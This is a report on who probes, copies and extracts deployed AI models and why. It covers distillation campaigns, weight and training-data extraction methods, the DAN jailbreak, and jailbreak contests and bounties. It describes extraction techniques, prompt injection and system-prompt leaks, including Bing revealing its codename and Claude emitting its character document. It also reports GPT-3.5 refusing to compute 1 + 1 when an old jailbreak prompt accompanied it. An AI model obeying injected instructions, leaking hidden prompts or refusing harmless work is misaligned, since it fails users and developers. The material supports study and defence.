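# Who probes, copies and takes apart deployed AI models, and why: researchers, jailbreakers, rival developers and governments

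## What a deployed model exposes, and who wants it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train it on a very large body of text, which produces a file of numbers called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Many companies therefore keep them on their own servers and sell answers through a chat product or an API, which lets a customer's software send queries and receive answers. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

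Once a model is on sale, outsiders question it for their own purposes. A university group checks whether it has memorised people's email addresses. A hobbyist tries to get it to answer a question it was trained to refuse, and a newspaper looks for its own articles in the replies. A competitor may collect millions of its answers to train its own model. Governments test these models and spy on their developers. What any of them can learn depends on how much of the model's workings outsiders can see.

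### One query, from prompt to answer

Suppose a railway has built a chat assistant on a commercial model, and a passenger types in a question about a late train. The railway's software puts a system prompt in front of the question. This is a set of standing instructions (be polite, discuss only our trains, never promise a refund) that the passenger normally doesn't see. The railway writes the system prompt here, whereas a model developer writes it for its own chat product.

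The combined text goes to the model developer's servers, which cut it into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. The model then builds its reply one token at a time, computing a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary at each step. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities by giving a token with logit z the probability e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the tokens. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The logarithms of these probabilities are called log-probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

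A user sees only the token the model chose. The scores of the tokens it didn't choose hold a good deal more information about the model, so a prober who can read them learns more from each query. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, apparently withholds these scores for its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer quotes an error message to that effect, and a post in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the practice to the model o1-preview. Both are customers' accounts. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, includes a sample reply with an empty list where the scores would go, but this is weak evidence because the sample request didn't ask for them.

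A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives the visible answer. OpenAI hides this text but charges for it. In one example from the guide, the model produces 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only 162. Customers can ask for a summary of the reasoning, though for the latest models OpenAI may first require them to verify their organisation.

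Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar rule. According to *Thinking*, a page of its manual, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A second model writes a summary, and on newer models the API leaves out even the summary unless the customer requests it. The reply also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer can't read this copy, but their software sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic has since tied the copy more tightly to the conversation and, on some models, to the account that produced it. In *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says it applied the conversation restriction to new accounts first because it sees the most copying there, and acknowledges that the restriction also affects legitimate software.

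OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that a model's working notes are especially valuable for training another model because they can contain information the final answer leaves out.

A prober can learn something even from a refusal. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that check traffic for forbidden uses and can stop a request before the answer begins or partway through it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer usually learns which policy area was at issue: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or a catch-all category. If the customer has arranged for a second model to take over a refused request, the reply names the model that answered. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has built the categories into its testing software, which records which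 kind of filter ended a test.

The model developer can see every stage: the system prompt, the chain of thought, the logits and the filters' verdicts. It can also see the account and payment details behind a query and compare traffic across thousands of accounts, which no single customer can do. Contracts limit what it keeps. OpenAI, for example, has a zero-data-retention arrangement for some organisations.

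Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can see as much of its working as its developer can. She writes the system prompt, reads the whole chain of thought and every logit, and can inspect the network's intermediate values. No outside filter blocks her, and she can weaken the model's trained refusals with further training. She still lacks the training data unless the developer published it too. She can't see other people's queries, and the developer can't see hers.

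### Four kinds of probing

**Copying a model's behaviour** requires only its ordinary answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses a limited number of queries to collect pairs of prompts and answers, then trains a second model to match the first model's answers as closely as possible. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission, which usually breaks the terms of service, the contract that a user accepts.

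Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, and Chinese officials defend distillation in general as a standard technique.

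Zhao and colleagues cite research in which such copies surpassed the original on relevant benchmarks. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, reports that distillation preserves selected skills in a smaller system but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Both can be true, because a benchmark measures only the skills its designers chose to include.

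**Recovering hidden parts** means obtaining something the developer meant to keep hidden: the weights (or parameters), the system prompt, the chain of thought, or text from the training data. According to the survey, complete recovery of the weights is impractical for models with billions of parameters, but partial recovery is possible. Researchers use the term model extraction both for recovering parameters from a model's answers and for copying its behaviour.

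In training-data extraction, the prober tries to get the model to reproduce text it has memorised. Zhao and colleagues count an attempt as successful when the output's similarity to a training document exceeds a fixed threshold. They note that average memorisation rates can look low even when rare or oddly formatted items, such as phone numbers, are much more exposed. For a stolen system prompt, they also require that the reconstruction make the model behave much as the original did.

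Probing or copying a deployed model doesn't require breaking into its developer's systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators of a campaign targeting hidden reasoning worked through the model's own replies, without breaking encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI considers the campaign consistent with an attempt to help train another model, so probing and copying can be part of the same effort. Hidden reasoning appears to be useful for such training. In an OpenAI study reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, student models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than those trained on summaries.

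**Mapping behaviour by tests** yields knowledge about a model without the need to copy any part of it. Testers try to find out how often the model errs, whom it treats unfairly, or what dangerous help it gives. One tool for this is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it was trained or instructed to refuse. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, usually with the owner's consent. A red teamer may type the same words as a hobbyist jailbreaker, in which case the difference is whether the owner agreed beforehand.

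**Taking apart weights** requires a copy of them. A researcher who has one can trace which internal numbers change when the model handles a given idea, switch some of them off and see how the answers change. She can also compare two models for signs that they share an origin. Because she does all this on her own machines, the developer can't stop her by banning an account.

### Who probes, and on what terms

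The same person can appear in more than one row of this table. Jailbreakers become paid red teamers, and academics work for institutes.

| Actor | Seeks | Pays | Risks | Publish or keep quiet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Findings about how models work and fail | API fees or computing time, and months of work | A banned account, a legal threat | Publish: an unread result earns no credit |
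| Jailbreakers | The challenge, a reputation, prize money, sometimes the forbidden answer itself | Mostly time | A ban; prosecution if they commit a crime with the answer | Torn: publishing brings fame and helps the developer close the gap |
| Authors and websites whose work developers scraped | Proof of the use of their work, then payment or removal | Lawyers and technical experts | Losing the case, and its costs | Quiet while gathering evidence, public in court |
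| Rival developers | Training material and a shorter route to a comparable model | Queries by the million, accounts, middlemen | Bans, lawsuits, sanctions | Keep quiet |
| Testing institutes | Evidence of dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Staff and computing, from public money | Loss of access where it rests on the developer's goodwill | Publish, holding back dangerous details |
| Intelligence agencies | Knowledge of foreign models, and flaws to exploit or repair | Staff and secret operations | Exposure and retaliation | Keep quiet, unless an accusation is useful |

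The exception in the last row dates from September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence service, joined the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI in publishing *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory accuses six firms by name, including Moonshot, which has not withdrawn its denial. The NSA would normally keep what it knows about foreign developers secret, but it decided that American companies needed some of that information.

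### When probing pays

The same ban can stop one prober and barely slow another. A simple comparison helps to explain why:

expected gain = V × p − C − d × F

Here V is the value of success, p the chance of success, C the cost of the queries, d the chance of detection and F the penalty if detected. The comparison measures everything in money, so it suits a firm better than a hobbyist who probes models for fun. An institute that tests by agreement faces almost no penalty.

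In a hypothetical case, an academic wants to recover a hidden part of a model, and a rival firm wants to copy the model's skills. The academic uses her own name and plans to publish, so the developer is certain to find out.

| Invented figures | Academic | Rival firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success, V | $60,000 | $50 million |
| Chance of success, p | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Query cost, C | $2,000 | $2 million |
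| Chance of detection, d | 1 | 0.9 |
| Penalty, F | $10,000 | $1 million |
| **Expected gain** | **$6,000** | **$17.1 million** |

Both the academic and the firm go ahead. If the penalties double, the academic faces an expected loss of $4,000 and drops the project, while the firm still expects to gain $16.2 million. It would take a penalty of $20 million to bring the firm's expected gain to zero. On these figures, a stricter rule against all probing stops the academic, who would have told the developer about the flaw, but doesn't stop the firm, which would not have.

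The real penalties for copying seem closer to the low end. Anthropic says it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, IBTimes UK reports. But according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, other accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Distillation is not in itself illegal, as The Straits Times notes. A much larger F would have to come from governments. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened covert copiers with sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it.

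Developers can also change the other terms. Anthropic raises C a little by charging for some refusals that arrive before any output, including refusals of requests to extract reasoning or build competing models, and says it does this to disrupt attempts at scale. Cutting p has a larger effect. If the invented firm's chance of success fell from 0.4 to 0.05, it would expect to lose $400,000. OpenAI ran automated attacks on its own models to test whether they would reveal reasoning from an earlier prompt. On average, the attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures cover single attacks that OpenAI devised, and a firm that fails to get the reasoning can still train on the answers.

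The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to alter their models' responses subtly when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the responses a copier collects are less valuable. This may well work against copiers, but it is also the measure most likely to hurt an honest researcher whom the developer mistakes for one. A banned researcher at least knows that something has happened, while one who receives altered answers could unknowingly publish careful measurements of a model that ordinary customers never use.

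## Researchers copy prediction services, and developers sell access instead of weights, 2016 to 2022

In 2016 the models on sale were much simpler than chatbots. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML trained models on customers' data, such as records of past loans, and answered queries to them over the internet. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people to use their models. Selling predictions this way relied on buyers being unable to copy the model from its answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that buyers could copy several common types of model.

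### Solving for the weights

The services returned a probability, often to many decimal places, along with a prediction such as "will repay". For logistic regression, one of the most widely used classification methods, a handful of these probabilities is enough to work out the whole model.

A logistic regression takes d numbers that describe a case, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b (the bias), and turns the total into a probability:

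p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on, up to the last of the d numbers. It follows from the formula that 1 − p is p multiplied by e^−(w·x + b). Dividing p by 1 − p therefore leaves e^(w·x + b), and taking logarithms gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The prober chose x and the service supplied p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the bias. Each query gives one linear equation, and d + 1 independent equations are enough to find d + 1 unknowns.

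Suppose a lender's model uses two numbers, income and debt, each measured as a distance from the average. Someone probing the model invents three applicants and pays for three predictions.

| Applicant (income, debt) | Probability returned | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5 |

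The bias is −1, the weight on income is 2 and the weight on debt is −0.5. She can now score any applicant herself. For (1, 1), the sum is 0.5 and the probability is about 0.62. If she had sent (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which lie on a straight line, she would have learned the sum of the two weights but not each weight.

A model trained on ten million loans costs no more to copy than one trained on a hundred, because the calculation doesn't depend on the number of loans. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy models of this type, and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. On Amazon's live service, they copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents. They also copied a decision tree (a branching series of tests) from BigML with 1,150 queries. The copies agreed with the originals on every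 input the researchers tried. They copied only models they had trained themselves, in their own accounts on the live services.

An obvious defence is to round the probabilities. With two decimal places, the prober in the example would get weights of about 1.99 and −0.52 and a bias of −0.99, which is close enough for most purposes. In the experiments, rounding to four or five places made no difference, and rounding to two or three weakened the attack without stopping it. Withholding the probabilities worked better, because the predicted class alone shows only which side of the dividing line a case falls on. Copying a simple two-way model then took about 50 times as many queries. For small neural networks, the researchers used 108,200 queries per model to reach 99% agreement, and they weren't sure that a copier who used even more would save money compared with paying for predictions as an ordinary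 customer.

### What counts as a good copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separated two aims in copying a model. A thief who wants to use or sell the copy cares about accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. An attacker who wants to use the copy to prepare an attack on the original cares about fidelity, the share of cases where both models give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

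If a spam filter sorts 90 out of 100 messages correctly, a copy that sorts all 100 correctly has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 90%, because it agrees with the original on only 90 messages. The copy is the better filter, but a spammer who studies it won't find the ten messages that the original sorts incorrectly. The strictest standard is functional equivalence, which requires the same output on every input. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still sorts attacks by these categories.

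Researchers could make a highly accurate copy with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues used 4,000 queries about photographs of house numbers to train a copy that was right 97.07% of the time, against 97.36% for the original. They gave the copier substantial help by providing the original's 73,257 training images without the labels.

Fidelity, meaning agreement with the original model's answers, was harder to achieve. Researchers trained copies of a small clothing classifier on the original's answers, and agreement on new pictures stopped at about 93%, even for a copier who had the original's exact training set. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs produce different models. When the researchers fixed both of these, tiny differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic still kept agreement below 94%. The original was right only about 90% of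 the time, so the exact limit probably reflects that classifier more than models in general.

To get past the ceiling, they calculated the weights directly instead of training a copy, much as in the loan example. This worked for networks with a single hidden layer when the service returned its raw scores at very high precision. Language models have many more layers, and the first people to copy one trained their copy on its answers.

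### Copying a language service with random words

A company could take BERT, an open-weight language model from Google, fine-tune it (train it a little further on examples of one task), and sell the result as a service. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) built such models as stand-ins for commercial ones and tried to copy them without any real examples of the task.

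The researchers made one set of queries from random words. For question answering, they strung words into a meaningless passage, then made a "question" by drawing words from the passage and putting a word such as "what" in front. A second set used real Wikipedia text but kept the scrambled questions. They then fine-tuned a fresh BERT on the answers. The costs below are estimates based on Google's prices for language services.

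| Task | Queries | Cost | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage (score for word overlap) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |
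| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not reported | 72.7% |

The yes-or-no results are weaker than the scores suggest, because a program that always gave the more common answer would score 62.1%. The five-dollar copy achieved only a third of the original's improvement over that baseline, and the $516 copy about three quarters. On real test questions, the copies usually agreed with the originals slightly more often than they were right. They agreed much less on nonsense. Given new random-word passages, the question-answering copy trained on random words scored only 50.5 out of 100 for overlap with the original's answers. Such a copy would be more useful to someone who wants to steal the service than to someone who wants to learn how the original treats strange inputs.

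Random-word queries were enough because the copier started with BERT, which had already been trained on English text and only had to learn the task. When Krishna and colleagues used a small network without this pretraining, it scored 55.9 on question answering after training on random-word queries, compared with 79.5 after training on real questions. The free BERT model made paid models easier to copy. It also weakened the defence that had worked best in 2016, which was to withhold the probabilities. Withholding them lowered the accuracy of the sentence-sentiment copy by only 0.1 percentage points, because the copier no longer used them to solve equations.

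They tested two other defences. The first was a classifier that detects nonsensical queries so that the service can return random answers. It was right about 99% of the time on the kinds of nonsense used in the attacks. But it was trained on one kind of nonsense, and someone copying the model could look for another kind that it missed or collect real questions instead. It could also flag an honest customer's unusual request as an attack.

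The second defence was watermarking. The service gives a deliberately wrong answer to one query in a thousand, including queries from honest customers, and keeps a list of these answers. A copy trained for long enough memorises them. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a watermarked copy repeated 87% of the planted answers, while an unmarked copy gave the same answers only 3% of the time. The owner can recognise a stolen model this way only if they can query it, and a thief who expects a watermark can retrain the copy to remove it.

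### GPT-2 repeats its training data

Copying a model's skill takes something from its developer, but a model may also have memorised material that belongs to other people. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues looked for memorised text in GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages.

The researchers had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages, some from no prompt and some from a few words of web text. They then looked for passages that were unusually predictable to GPT-2, in some cases by comparing the probability it assigned to a passage with a smaller model's, or with how well an ordinary file compressor shrank the text. Common phrases are predictable by all of these measures, but a stranger's phone number should be predictable only to a model trained on it. The researchers picked 1,800 candidates and searched for them online,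 and OpenAI checked them against its unpublished training data. The search confirmed that 604 were memorised. With the best combination of methods, 67 of 100 candidates were memorised.

Most of the 604 passages were text such as news headlines, licences and error logs. But 46 contained the names of people who weren't in the news, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details. Some strings appeared in only one document. The 604 passages are 0.1% of everything GPT-2 generated, which is a minimum because nobody checked 598,200 of the passages it generated.

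A language model can memorise a few thousand passages with almost no effect on its average error over eight million web pages. Many researchers had previously thought that a model memorised its data only if it overfitted, meaning that it did much better on its training text than on new text. GPT-2's average error on training text was only about 10% lower than on new text, so by that reasoning there was little to extract.

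Larger models memorised more. One web page in the training data listed the same links repeatedly, and the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times. A medium version reproduced half of those links and the smallest version none. This evidence comes from a single page. GPT-2 also went through its training data about 12 times, so it was trained on each of those links roughly 400 times or more, and a model trained on its data only once might need more repetition. Even so, the finding contradicted the idea that a large training set protects the people in it, and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later reported extracting memorised text from ChatGPT.

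### Novelty and prior notice

Academics need new results, and each of these groups said what was new in its own. Tramèr and colleagues believed theirs was the first practical method for copying a decision tree exactly. Jagielski's group claimed the first practical attack that recovers a functionally equivalent network from ordinary queries. Krishna's group did not need meaningful text for its attack, and Carlini's moved from small laboratory models to a large one. The need for new results pushes researchers toward bigger and more widely used models, where a published flaw can do more harm.

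The researchers tried to limit harm mainly by choosing their targets carefully and notifying the companies affected. Tramèr's group told the affected services in February 2016, months before publishing. Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 partly because its training text was already public. They informed OpenAI, masked personal details and got permission from the person whose entry they partly printed. They accepted that publication would help some malicious people, but judged that it would help defenders more.

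The vendors had reasons to cooperate. Google employees co-wrote three of the four papers, OpenAI employees were among Carlini's co-authors, and Microsoft helped fund Tramèr's work, which covered Microsoft's own service. A company would rather learn about a weakness from a researcher than from someone using it to steal. But a company can more easily tolerate attacks on test accounts and a model it has already given away than attacks on a product that brings in most of its revenue.

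### OpenAI withholds GPT-2, then rents out GPT-3

Carlini's group could generate 600,000 passages freely because by 2020 anyone could download GPT-2. OpenAI had at first withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data, releasing only a technical paper and a much smaller version in February 2019. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the full model could help people mass-produce misleading news, abuse, spam and phishing messages, or impersonate others online. It admitted that other groups could rebuild the model, and said it was buying time for a discussion. It wasn't sure the decision was right and called it an experiment.

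Many researchers thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction from academics who study language, who claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar called the decision the "opposite of open", and AI researcher Mark Riedl complained that withholding the model made it look more impressive while preventing anyone from replicating it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

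OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Wired's *OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) adds that two recent master's graduates had recreated it. These replications show that Riedl was wrong to say nobody could replicate the model. They also weaken OpenAI's case for the delay, because it held back only people without the skill or money to train their own.

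The delay did leave time for some research. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Programs for detecting machine-written text were right a little over 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought a usable one would need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-2*. It later explained that it had seen no significant misuse, but this is weak evidence because nobody could reliably detect GPT-2's text.

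In June 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API. It said that sales would help pay for its research, and that an API would let it cut off people who used the model for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes the company calling this approach "inherently safer" than releasing a model and being unable to adjust access to it later.

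The press noticed how well the two reasons fitted together. Hern (2020), in *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, described the product as a "rentable version" of the tool OpenAI had once thought too dangerous to release. *Why the nonprofit OpenAI made GPT-3 a commercial product* recalls an awkward statement OpenAI made when it announced Microsoft's investment in 2019, that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would mean "changing our focus".

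The safety argument has merit, because no one can recall weights once people have downloaded them. But a company protecting its income would also withhold them, so an outsider can't infer from the decision alone which reason mattered more. Withholding the weights also made the complaint about replication more serious. Researchers could examine GPT-2's weights on their own computers, but with GPT-3 they could only send queries, at OpenAI's price and for as long as OpenAI let them keep their accounts.

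## Jailbreakers: from hobby to paid contests, 2022 to 2026

GPT-3's customers were mostly programmers and companies. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was free and took ordinary English, so anyone could try to make it break its rules. Many people did and posted screenshots on Twitter and Reddit. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports that accounts of faults appeared within hours whenever a major company released a new language model. Attacking a computer system had usually taken technical training, but one person interviewed for the paper set jailbreaking as a game for friends and family.

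Many early jailbreaks used role-play. In the best known, DAN (short for "do anything now"), users asked ChatGPT to play a character without rules, and they shared many versions of the prompt.

Other users wanted to read the instructions that developers had hidden. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, to a limited number of people. Within days Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to print its system prompt, which gave the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney, and told it not to reveal that name. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine. Liu's original prompt soon stopped working, but he found another way to get the text. A leaked system prompt shows outsiders what a developer asked its model to do, but not whether the model does it. In this case, the chatbot broke at least one of its rules by revealing its codename.

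### Why people jailbreak

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They began with the people who posted most about breaking language models and asked each to suggest others. The group included employees of Microsoft and Google, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

More than half of the participants acted mainly out of interest, in their own time. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many were also worried about the technology. One of them wanted the public to understand that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't have his models under control. Attention was another motive, and one participant was pleased that about 100,000 people had seen ChatGPT's version of a pop song in the style of Chaucer. A few were professional red teamers, and another participant hoped to be hired as one.

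The researchers avoid exact counts, so their study can't show whether curiosity was more common than concern. It also covers only people who posted openly. All of them said they meant no harm, and the researchers included harmless intent in their definition of red teaming. A fraudster who jailbreaks a chatbot to write scam messages would be unlikely to post about it or agree to an hour-long video call with academics.

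Some jailbreakers object to the restrictions themselves. The most famous, who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, started a Discord group for sharing ways past the restrictions on new models. Pliny dislikes being told what not to do, according to Global Village Space's summary of an interview. Pliny also publishes prompt templates openly, leads a group of 28 hackers called BT6 and turned down a challenge from Anthropic, according to *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast's description of its interview with Pliny.

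These motives affect what people do after finding a jailbreak. Those who worry about safety want the developer to fix it, while those who think the model should have answered in the first place would rather the jailbreak kept working, and may hide it from the developer for as long as possible.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, shared by 803 accounts. About 79% of the accounts shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept working on them for more than 100 days. The busiest posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to newer models as companies released them.

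The researchers then sorted the jailbreak prompts by wording into 131 groups, which they call communities. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. These small groups involved two accounts and lasted 42 days on average, compared with 24 accounts and 208 days for the larger ones. People copied and varied the jailbreaks that worked, while most of the others soon disappeared. One group took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The researchers think this delay may have been intentional, because Discord users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly.

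To test the jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's rules restricted. They checked the questions by hand and put them to three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT. The table gives the share of questions the model answered.

| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Average of the widely shared jailbreaks | Best of them |
|---|---|---|---|
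| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the categories included legal advice and political lobbying, which ChatGPT usually provided without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks made more difference to dangerous requests. In March, GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

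In November, adding a jailbreak to a question made GPT-3.5 less likely to answer it. The model even refused to work out 1 + 1 when the sum came with one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard, and the refusal of simple sums suggests that it reacted to the wording of the jailbreaks regardless of the question. Light rewording brought the best prompt's success rate back up to as much as 85.7%. Three of the less popular jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

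The researchers had reported their results to OpenAI, three other developers and one of the websites. By the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, a research group that had released one of the models, had acknowledged the report.

### Companies and institutes offer prizes

By then developers were also inviting people to attack their models. In August 2023, about 2,200 visitors to DEF CON 31, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, took 50-minute turns testing models from eight developers. They held more than 17,000 conversations. Such an event can reveal many simple faults, but 50 minutes is too short to work patiently at a strong safeguard.

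Anthropic wanted to know whether patient attackers could beat a new set of classifiers. Its staff wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had Claude generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a whole range of forbidden questions. It ran this programme through HackerOne, a company that manages rewards for reporting security flaws. A public challenge with questions about chemical weapons followed in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of both.

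UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest that spring, sponsored by developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its targets were AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a shop's payment system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results.

| Contest | Participants | Effort | Successes | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty | 183 | Over 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000 on offer |
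| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours | Four people or teams passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 paid |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 | $171,800 in prizes |

The total of 339 participants in the public challenge may be too low. Anthropic's chart shows the same number of people passing the first question, so the total apparently leaves out anyone who failed it.

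Few participants can have earned much. Anthropic's challenge paid an average of about $15 per hour of effort, but four winners received all the money. The agent contest's prizes come to about $86 per participant, or less than $3 per successful attack. Most people who enter such contests must either enjoy them, want the reputation, or overestimate their chances. Money may still affect how hard the best participants try. Anthropic announced its main prizes on the third day of the challenge, and nobody passed all eight questions until the sixth day. Participants also had more time to practise by then, so the prizes may not have been the reason.

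Anthropic's bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, which sounds reassuring until one compares it with the challenge, where one turned up in 3,700 hours. Suppose that people find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then

e^(−3000/3700) ≈ 0.44

So a system no stronger than the one in the challenge would still have had a 44% chance of the bounty's clean result. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a later version, reports over 1,700 hours of testing in which no attack got answers to all eight questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. By the same calculation, a system no stronger than the one in the challenge would have had a 63% chance of that result. A rate based on one success is very uncertain, but it shows that a few thousand hours without a success can't rule out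 a weakness that a determined group would find.

The agent contest tested a different kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other document, and the agent follows them when it reads the document. The victim may be a user who asked for nothing improper. Across 44 scenarios and 22 models, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. Participants got every model to commit every kind of violation at least once.

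Gray Swan has since made this a regular event. It has held rounds on indirect injection since late 2025, including four between April and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also paying for a three-week bounty on agents that companies already sell. The bounty should be a better test than the simulated tools of 2025, because an attack has to work on the product customers use.

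### A user recovers Claude's character document

In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss was questioning Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had just released, when the model began to produce fragments of a document with a title like "soul overview", as The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* recounts. None of these prizes covered what he went on to recover, a text of about 14,000 tokens describing the values and character Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

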